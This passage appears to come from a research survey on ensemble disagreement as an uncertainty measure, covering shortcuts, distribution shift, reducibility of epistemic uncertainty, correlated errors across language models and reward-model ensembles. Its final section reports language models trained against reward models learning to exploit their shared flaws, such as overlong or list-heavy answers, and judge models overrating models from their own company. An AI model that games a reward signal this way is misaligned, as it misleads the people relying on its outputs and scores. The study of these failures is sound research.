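Suppose two members forecast "cow" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, so the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. If 70% of the pictures in the group are cows, the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true frequency is also 0.01, and the spread is accurate. If only half are cows, the average squared distance is 0.05. The extra 0.04 is the square of the error both members share, so epistemic calibration amounts to assuming that no group has a shared error.

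Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the average forecast. Two inputs with an average forecast of 0.7 are equally likely to be cows, even if the members agree on one and disagree on the other. The spread still measures how far individual members' forecasts are from the group's frequency.

Hoarau fairly presents the result as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, because the two define the truth differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for one input, while Hoarau compares it with the frequency over a group of inputs that produce the same outputs. If an ensemble relies on the background, a cow on a beach falls into the same group as camels in the desert. With one such cow among a thousand pictures, the group's frequency of camels is 0.999. The members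 all give "camel" a probability of 1, which is almost perfectly calibrated for the group but completely wrong for the cow.

### Calibration under a change of distribution

Suppose all pictures with sand in the original source show camels, and every member of the ensemble gives "camel" a probability of 1. The spread and the error are both 0, so this group of pictures meets Hoarau's condition exactly. If the ensemble is then used on a new collection where half the pictures with sand show cows, the members give the same forecasts, so the spread is still 0, but the average squared distance from the true frequency is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Only labels from the new collection would reveal the change.

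Hoarau did not run an experiment to test a change of distribution. The measure of epistemic calibration groups labelled examples by the forecasts of all the ensemble's members, so the number of possible groups grows quickly as members are added. For yes-or-no tasks built from handwritten digits, the calibration error of a deep ensemble rounded to 0.00, but its accuracy was 99% or higher, so the spread and the error had little room to differ. In a simpler task, randomly corrupting the training inputs raised the calibration error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) almost tenfold.

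Other studies suggest that calibration often fails when the data shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found much worse calibration on two shifted collections, ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Agreement between models still ranked performance well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, the worse calibrated of the two. Agreement can therefore help compare performance even when it gives the wrong error rate, but the ranking doesn't identify which images a unanimous ensemble gets wrong.

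Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that three earlier ways of estimating accuracy without labels became less reliable as the true error grew. This makes them least reliable under a large shift, when users need them most. Rosenfeld and Garg instead look for a classifier that disagrees with the model as much as possible on the new inputs, and use it to derive an upper limit on the model's error. The limit held in nearly all their tests, but it applies to the average error over a collection of inputs and depends on an assumption about the true labels.

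### Forecasters and common shocks

Economists met a similar problem when they used disagreement among forecasters to measure uncertainty about the economy. In *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) divide each forecaster's error into a part common to everyone and a part specific to that forecaster. They show that

forecast uncertainty = disagreement + perceived variability of future common shocks.

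If all forecasters expect inflation of 2.5%, their disagreement is zero, but each may still think that an energy crisis could push inflation much higher. Lahiri and Sheng find support for their formula in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a US survey in which forecasters give probabilities as well as single numbers.

Inflation in 2022 shows how large a common error can be. According to a column in The Japan Times (2022), the consensus of 50 private forecasters in mid-2021 was that US consumer prices would rise 2.5% in 2022. By late December, prices had risen 6% over twelve months even without food and energy. According to the Economics Observatory, the Bank of England forecast in November 2021 that UK inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022, and a month later the European Central Bank forecast 3.2% for the eurozone. Actual inflation was 9.2% in both places. The banks were forecasting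 different economies, so the gap between their forecasts is not strictly disagreement, but their errors were nearly the same.

A shared shortcut is only partly like a future shock. All forecasters face the same shock because it has not happened yet and nobody can look it up. A shared shortcut is a mistake about a relation that already exists, so one labelled picture of a cow on sand is evidence against the shortcut. Forecasters can also allow for shocks by giving wide ranges, which is how Lahiri and Sheng could estimate the missing term. Members that share a perfectly fitting shortcut make confident predictions, so their stated uncertainty also leaves out the error.

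Lahiri and Sheng conclude that disagreement is a reliable substitute for uncertainty only if the forecasting environment is stable, and that its reliability also depends on how far ahead the forecasters are predicting. The formulas for the ten judges show how instability can mislead. Someone who learned to estimate error variance from disagreement when the correlation was 0.5 would take a disagreement of 0.18 to mean an error variance of 0.22. If the correlation had since risen to 0.8, the same disagreement could accompany an error variance of 0.82.

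## Will more data remove the uncertainty?

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. By that definition, an ensemble trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand should become less uncertain about a cow on the beach as its training set grows. Whether more data can have this effect depends on what the new pictures show.

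### The usual definition

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". They expected the large data sets common in computer vision to remove most of it. Heiss and colleagues still use much the same definition. They say that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty.

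Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means. The obvious answer is that uncertainty can be reduced by seeing more examples, with the source of the data and the set of candidate rules fixed. A good learner will then eventually find the rule with the lowest expected loss on that source. But if every cow in the source stands on grass, the shape rule and the background rule have the same expected loss, so more examples won't settle how to classify a cow on a beach. The dictionary in their Swahili example is a different source of data rather than a larger sample of what the person had already seen.

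### The two-region construction

Young objected in June 2026 that the usual definition is incomplete unless it specifies which data, and proved this with a small example. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J once, before anyone collects data. In region 0, each label is a separate fair coin toss, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training examples come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label Y in region 1.

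The training data have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so they reveal nothing about J, however many there are. Since Y equals J, they reveal nothing about Y either:

H(Y | data) = 1 bit.

Someone who knew J would also know Y, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty:

H(Y | J, data) = 0 bits.

The difference between the two is the mutual information between J and Y, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is 1 bit, and would still be 1 bit after a million more examples from region 0. A single label from region 1 equals J, so observing it reduces the mutual information to zero.

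(This mutual information comes from the true probabilities of J. Measured disagreement has the same form, but it puts the ensemble's members in place of the real possibilities.)

Young concludes that researchers can't keep both the measure and the literal definition. The measure counts the whole bit as epistemic, but the definition excludes it because more training data never removes it. The bit would then have to be aleatoric, so the "irreducible" part would contain uncertainty that one observation eliminates.

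### The same argument for cows and camels

Young doesn't apply the construction to shortcuts, but it needs little change to cover them. Suppose a learner receives pictures labelled only "A" or "B", where all the A pictures show cows on grass and all the B pictures show camels on sand. The hidden bit is now whether the animal or the background determines the label, that is, whether "A" means "cow" or "grass".

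Every training picture gets the same label under both meanings, so the training set is equally likely whichever meaning is true. The proof only requires that the distribution of labels doesn't depend on the hidden bit, so it applies here even though these labels are perfectly predictable and those in region 0 were random. A learner that initially considers the two meanings equally likely therefore has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about a cow on sand, however many ordinary pictures it has seen, until one labelled cow on sand shows which meaning is true.

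The size of the uncertainty depends on the learner's starting beliefs. If the learner gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 before seeing any data, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the ordinary pictures don't change that number either. A person who reads the label "cow" has no such uncertainty, because they learned the word elsewhere.

One label is enough only if labels are never wrong. In Young's noisy version, labels in region 1 don't always match J. If they match 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits. One label from region 1 reduces it to 0.21 bits on average, and ten reduce it to less than 0.01.

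### Three classes of uncertainty

Young replaces the two-way split with three classes. Let E be the current epistemic uncertainty, E_same the lowest value it could reach with unlimited further examples from the training source, and E_other the lowest value it could reach if the learner could also use another source. Then

reducible by more of the same data = E − E_same,

reducible only by data gathered differently = E_same − E_other.

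Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains for someone who knows the hidden bit. In the noise-free construction, E and E_same are both 1 bit and E_other is 0, so all the uncertainty is in the last class.

| Class | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A distant silhouette that could be either animal | No further examples, if the picture is all there is to go on |
| Reducible by more of the same data | A breed of cow that the source contains but the training set so far doesn't | More pictures from the same source |
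| Reducible only by data gathered differently | A cow on sand, if the source contains none | A labelled cow on sand from elsewhere |

In practice, the last two classes run into each other. Suppose a fraction η of the source's pictures show cows on sand, with correct labels. The learner's 1 bit of uncertainty disappears as soon as one of them turns up, so the expected uncertainty after n pictures is

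(1 − η)ⁿ bits.

If η is one in a thousand, that is 0.90 bits after 100 pictures, 0.37 after 1,000 and almost nothing after 10,000. Young proves a similar result for noisy labels. More data from the same source always removes the uncertainty eventually if η is above zero, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. With only 100 pictures, a source with very few cows on sand is hardly better than a source with none.

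These figures describe what an ideal learner could infer. Real networks may do worse, since the networks Shah and colleagues studied kept relying on the simplest cue even when that cue allowed at most 95% accuracy. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly limits the theoretical guarantee to cases where the data are infinite and sufficiently cover the input space, and the learner is flexible enough to represent the true relation.

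In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define reducible uncertainty as the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after infinitely many new examples. The result depends on the policy for collecting those examples. In the two-region construction, sampling only region 0 gives a reducible uncertainty of 0 bits, while also sampling region 1 gives 1 bit. The policy can stop affecting the result if the learner updates its beliefs exactly, its model is correct and the examples cover the input space densely, but they describe these conditions as very strict.

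A learner can also lack computation or model capacity, so Alamri and colleagues suggest asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty. They trained networks on an artificial two-class problem with a curved boundary and known probabilities. Networks with only one or two units in each hidden layer were more uncertain than they should have been, even with 20,000 examples. Because more data didn't remove this excess, it looked like noise, but wider networks removed it. Kirchhof and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such an excess is aleatoric. Only those who take the model class as given, rather than allowing a better one, count it that way.

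In another of Alamri and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its forecasts were far from the true probabilities. As the training set grew, its forecasts became less confident and more accurate. A rise in a model's estimated uncertainty can therefore be a sign that it has learned something.

### When every member hedges

Measured disagreement may fall even if epistemic uncertainty stays high. Young proves this for networks that train on a long stream of small tasks, each with its own hidden bit. In each task, the network receives labels from region 0, predicts a label in region 1 and is then scored against the right answer. The labels from region 0 don't help it predict the label in region 1, and the answer is 1 in half of the tasks, so a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest log loss.

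The theorem assumes that there is a single best predictor and that every member converges to it during training. Disagreement then goes to zero for an ensemble of any size. The epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it depends on the task and not on the training.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and region-1 labels that matched the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, which is the 0.53 bits from before (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Measured disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The early disagreement came from the networks' random starting weights, so it wasn't a rough estimate of the true uncertainty.

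The standard decomposition still gives about 1 bit of total uncertainty for the trained ensemble, nearly all of it aleatoric, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. A user who trusted this split would conclude that there was nothing left to learn, although a few labels from region 1 would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty.

For disagreement to equal the true value, half of the members would have to forecast 0.9 and the other half 0.1. But those forecasts have a higher average log loss across tasks than a forecast of 0.5, just as they did for evenly split labels. Training therefore removes the differences that would have represented the missing knowledge. Calibration checks don't reveal the problem, because half of the answers forecast at 0.5 turn out to be 1.

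### Hedged agreement is not a shared shortcut

In Young's experiment, the ensemble members all make similarly uncertain predictions. In an ensemble that has learned the background rule, the members all confidently classify the cow on the beach as a camel. Measured disagreement is close to zero in both cases, but total uncertainty is about 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second, so a user gets a warning only in the first case.

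The collapse theorem isn't evidence that ensembles share shortcuts. Its networks hedge because their training repeatedly includes inputs from region 1 with changing labels. A standard deep ensemble trained on cows on grass and camels on sand gets no training images of cows on sand, so nothing in its training rewards hedging on them.

### When many solutions fit

Young's other theorem about ensembles is closer to that situation. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The variance between ensemble members is again α²‖Px‖², as it was for the grey digits. Here α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the unconstrained part of the input.

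The theorem compares this with the correct answer. If the true weights are themselves random with scale τ, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data has variance

τ²‖Px‖².

The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the true variance. If the starting weights are a tenth as large as they should be, the variance is a hundred times too low. In a test with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 models, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. The measured variance equalled the true variance only when α equalled τ.

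Young takes the two theorems to show that disagreement follows the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. For linear models that is too strong. Both formulas contain ‖Px‖², so the error factor is the same for every input, and ranking inputs by disagreement would put them in exactly the right order. What the user can't trust is the size of the number. (The order could also be wrong if some of the true weights were likely to be larger than others.)

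The formula can also produce a shared shortcut, which takes only two weights to see. Describe each picture by a shape score of +1 for a cow or −1 for a camel, and a background score of +3 for grass or −3 for sand. The model should output +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The training pictures only require that

w_shape + 3w_background = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training from very small starting weights leads to about 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for background, because the stronger signal moves its weight faster. For a cow on sand, the output is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means "camel".

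For that picture, ‖Px‖² is 3.6. With α = 0.1, the members' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.19 around −0.8, so practically all of them predict "camel". If the true weights have scale τ = 1, the correct standard deviation is 1.9, and "cow" is still quite possible. More pictures of the usual kind would repeat the same equation, so these numbers would not change.

### Did "reducible" always mean reducible by some data?

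Few researchers would claim that more of the same data always helps. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls uncertainty epistemic if more data, improved modelling or better theory could in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also write "in principle". The cow on sand is not a counterexample to this weaker definition, because some data would settle it. Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the two-way split in a similar way. According to Alamri and colleagues' summary of their argument, what counts as reducible depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the features or the candidate rules may change.

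Young replies that this defence gives up the original claim about training data and makes reducibility depend on what data one can collect, which is the point of the three classes. The literal definition is also still used in practice, even if nobody defends it in print. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. Researchers validate uncertainty estimates by showing that they shrink as the data set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this decline built into its formula.

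De Jong and colleagues retrained ensembles on 1% to 100% of the data and found that measured disagreement closely followed the resulting error. However, the experiment could only test the part of the uncertainty that more of the same data removes. An estimate could pass this test and still be zero for every image of a cow on a beach.

The point about collecting data is weaker. A system with a good way of choosing examples from a large unlabelled pool might find the few cows on sand in it. Young's proof that further labels are useless applies only when the pool contains no cows on sand.

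Young acknowledges that the idea behind the proof is older. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, argued that where uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. For example, differences between annotators come from the data and usually count as irreducible, but clearer guidelines can reduce them. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, observed that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

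### A test for data that can't help

It would be useful to know in advance that more of the same data won't help. Young proposes a test that can sometimes rule this out. It relies on an identity for the value of a new observation Z:

reduction in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z | data) − I(J; Z | Y, data).

The first term is the information Z gives about the hidden bit J. The second is the information Z would give about J if the answer Y were already known. If observations from the training source look the same whatever J is, the first term is zero. The second is never negative, so the epistemic uncertainty can't fall.

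Epistemic uncertainty can rise with more data, though. Suppose J and Y are independent coin tosses, and Z records only whether they match. Before anyone sees Z, learning J wouldn't help predict Y, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y is all aleatoric. Afterwards, anyone who learned J could work out Y, so the same bit is epistemic. The total hasn't changed. Young also found a small rise in a more realistic simulation of smooth random curves, from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

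The test's null hypothesis is that the training source reveals nothing about J. The test compares the average epistemic uncertainty for a small and a larger number of training points, over many simulated data sets. If the uncertainty falls by more than sampling error could explain, the hypothesis is rejected, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection. Young used 2 and 24 training points, with 8,000 simulated data sets for each. The test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs with informative data and in none of the ten runs with uninformative data.

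If the uncertainty doesn't fall with more data, that proves much less than a fall would. The data may be reducing the uncertainty too slowly to detect, as when only one in a million pictures from a source shows a cow on sand.

The test also needs a known prior, meaning a list of the possible values of J, their probabilities and the data each would produce. Without that list, nobody can calculate the epistemic uncertainty that the test compares. The list is available for simulations and for systems trained entirely on artificial tasks, but not for an ordinary collection of photographs. Someone who could include "the background fixes the label" in the list would already suspect the shortcut, and could check for it by photographing a cow on sand.

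Measured disagreement is no substitute, because it can fall for reasons unrelated to the hidden bit. In the collapse experiment, it fell almost to zero just because training went on longer. If the test used measured disagreement, such a fall would look like proof that the data had helped. Young leaves open whether a weaker test could work without a known prior.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty estimates with the truth. They built 13 partly artificial data sets for which they could calculate how plausible each possible relation between inputs and labels was, given the data. Most of the methods they tested followed the spread of those possible relations more closely than they followed the model's expected error, because they did not capture the model's bias.

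## Do language models and reward models share confident errors?

Language models repeat some wrong answers almost every time they are asked, and models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Uncertainty estimates based on variation between answers miss these errors. It is harder to show that a shortcut causes the errors, and the most controlled evidence comes from an experiment with invented people.

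### Four ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The simplest uncertainty score combines these probabilities. A low combined probability may mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the fact can be worded in many ways.

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, a language model groups the answers that imply each other, and the score is the entropy over the groups. Suppose six of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital say Canberra in various words, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The semantic entropy is then 1.30 bits. If all ten say Sydney, it is 0.

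Another method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the score. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Training it requires outside labels marking answers right or wrong, which the other scores don't need.

Ten answers from one model all come from the same weights and vary only because the sampling is random, so they are not an ensemble of ten models. In the standard decomposition, their spread estimates the entropy of one member's forecast, which belongs to the aleatoric term. This spread does not indicate how a differently trained model would answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

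In a large-scale test of repeated answers, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) had 53 participants in a graduate computer science course write their own prompts and draw 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

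For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, so a different prompt would often not have exposed the error. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the apparent confidence depended on an option's position in the list, so some of the agreement had nothing to do with science.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compare a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples. They call a wrong most likely answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs in meaning.

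Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model can therefore be more accurate overall while a consistency check misses a larger share of its remaining errors.

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, both with the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of scores across four models and two question sets. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

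| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe combined with a probe of another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the definition selects errors whose samples all agree. Their semantic entropy is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, so they can tie with correct answers but can't look more uncertain. If 90% of the correct answers also had zero entropy, the expected score would be 0.45. Differences in sampling or grouping could explain the few scores just above 0.5. The declines for token probabilities and probes are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

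The proposed remedy gives the question and answer to a second language model and trains a probe on that model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe of the model that wrote the answer. For errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, its own probe scored 0.825, a probe of the larger Llama3.1-70B scored 0.874, and the best combination scored 0.879. Most of the gain came from using a stronger second model. With the smaller Llama3.2-3B, the second probe alone scored only 0.813 but the combination reached 0.845, so the two models contributed different information.

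### The surname experiment

None of these results shows why a model repeats an error. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested one possible cause by controlling a correlation in the training data. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. They linked each surname to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

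A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person gets the value linked to their surname, and otherwise one chosen uniformly at random from all possible values. The researchers trained small language models on biographies of 10,000 people, with 50 differently worded texts for each person, and taught them to answer questions about half of those people. Another 10,000 people never appeared in the biographies.

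Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. This happened with both scores based on token probabilities and probes of internal activations. It also happened when the researchers added the biographies to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

As the correlation ρ between surname and birth city grows, entropy becomes less useful for telling an informed guess from a memorised fact. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. For an unknown person, the best forecast gives the surname's usual city a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/200 and divides the rest evenly among the other cities. Its entropy is 7.6 bits at ρ = 0, 4.8 bits at 0.5 and 1.2 bits at 0.9, compared with close to 0 for a person whose city the model has memorised.

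Wang and colleagues also tried to teach models to answer "I don't know" about people absent from the biographies. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so an unusual name didn't indicate that a person was unknown. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

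Their mathematical analysis uses inputs from two regions. In one, an input's position predicts its label with 99% probability. In the other, labels are random and a model can only memorise them. They prove that a certain class of models that fit every training example and still generalise will be confident about new inputs in the predictable region. The models' output there approaches 0.98, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. A model that memorises each example separately can avoid this, but it learns nothing it can apply to new inputs.

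That confidence is not a mistake by the usual standard, since 99% of the labels in the region follow the pattern. Likewise, at ρ = 0.9 a guess from the surname would be right for about 90% of unknown people, because the same generator produced them. The guess would be wrong for the exceptions, and for many more people if the link between names and places changed. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can't be used to tell recall from inference. Whether a confident inference counts as an error depends on whether the user wanted a good guess or a known fact.

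### What co-occurrence can establish

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for these models, so the researchers estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They took each model's most common answer over ten attempts and calculated

co-occurrence = articles that mention both question and answer entities / articles that mention either.

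If one entity appears in 100 articles, the other in 50, and 30 of these articles mention both, the co-occurrence is 30/120 = 0.25.

Models repeated themselves more and rated their confidence higher when co-occurrence was high. For the two smaller open models, the researchers could also run detectors that need token probabilities or activations. All of these detectors became worse at finding wrong answers as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest of five co-occurrence groups.

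These results show that confidence and detection vary with co-occurrence, but not that the association was misleading. True facts also make names appear together. Paris and France, for example, share many articles because Paris is in France. The results also don't show that the models used the association, because Wikipedia is only a stand-in for their training data and well-known entities may differ from obscure ones in other ways that affect confidence. In the surname experiment, by contrast, the researchers changed the correlation themselves, so they could attribute the effect to it.

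### The same wrong answer from different companies

Asking a different model helps only if it makes different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' errors using existing answers from 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

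On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, which mostly offers ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the analysis accounted for company, architecture and size.

Wrong answer keys might explain part of the last finding. If the key for a question is wrong, two models that answer correctly appear to make the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of a more accurate model.

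When one model grades another's answers, it will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same error. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

The overlap looks much smaller in the study of self-consistent errors, where Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The two figures are not directly comparable. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right, and the answers were free text. A second model may therefore correct many of the first model's errors and still tend to give the same wrong answer when it fails.

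Later studies found shared errors in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In Ding's exploratory comparison with three Claude models, the two smaller ones shared wrong answers with GPT models more often than expected by chance.

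### Failing together without agreeing

Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers and measured how often they all failed on the same question. On competition mathematics, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems.

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all the models fail on the same question. For example, three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and different arrangements of their errors give different rates. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail on 1/8 of the questions. If the third model is right exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, they never all fail. If it is wrong exactly in those cases, they all fail on 1/4 of the questions.

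A simple calculation shows how a common cause of error limits the benefit of adding models. Suppose that 5% of questions mislead every model, and that on the rest each model fails independently 30% of the time. Two models then both fail on 13.6% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot lower the rate below 5%. In the mathematics test, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate.

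Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share, because a large group of models choosing among four options will probably include one that picks the right letter by luck. For each of 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, the models all failed on the same 10.

If all models are wrong but give different answers, their disagreement still provides a warning. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports figures that separate this case from the one where all models give the same wrong answer. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29 items. On the other 22 of the 51, they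 split between the two wrong labels.

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so by the earlier formula for panels of judges, the nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Some of these errors may be due to ambiguous items. The right label was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If all nine models chose a reading that 45 of the 100 people favoured, that would count as nine errors, even if no shortcut was involved.

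### How much does a different family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families may bring little benefit. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong at the same time in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's is therefore a poor choice if it is also much less accurate.

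Researchers trained probes on 15 open-weight models from five families to classify claims as true or false. With one type of probe, using models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Probes that read the models' activations made errors at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. After the researchers adjusted the written answers to accept claims as often as the probes did, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes 9.1%. The probes' rate was lower because they were more accurate.

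Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They show each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, so they share an error. The method relies on knowing that one claim in each pair is false, so it is consistent with the proof that scores alone can't reveal a common error.

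The test misses models that consistently reverse the truth. If "smaller" is correct but both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they look like two models that agree on a correct answer. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models both accepted were false, but the test could certify an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

### Reward models that prefer the same flaws

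Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model also makes their shared errors worse, because the language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores well. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the language model learns to write long answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, using different initial weights and a different sample of text each time. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per size and task.

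The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about answers selected for high scores. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, while those from other runs gave these answers much lower scores. The researchers also generated many candidate summaries of each online post and kept the one that the largest reward models scored highest. A stronger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining had.

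They also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from the average, to lower the scores of answers on which the members disagreed. This generally made little difference compared with the plain average.

Separate pretraining did not remove the flaws the reward models shared. Language models trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long and copied much more from the original post. When rewarded for factual accuracy, they wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. On a dialogue task, lists rose from about 8% of answers in the human preference data to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

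Length resembles a shortcut like the one in the cows and camels example, because the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The list format fits that definition less well, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the preference data gave no direct reason to favour them. The reward models may have acquired a preference for lists in pretraining, or extrapolated in the same direction from other features.

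### When averaging reward models helps

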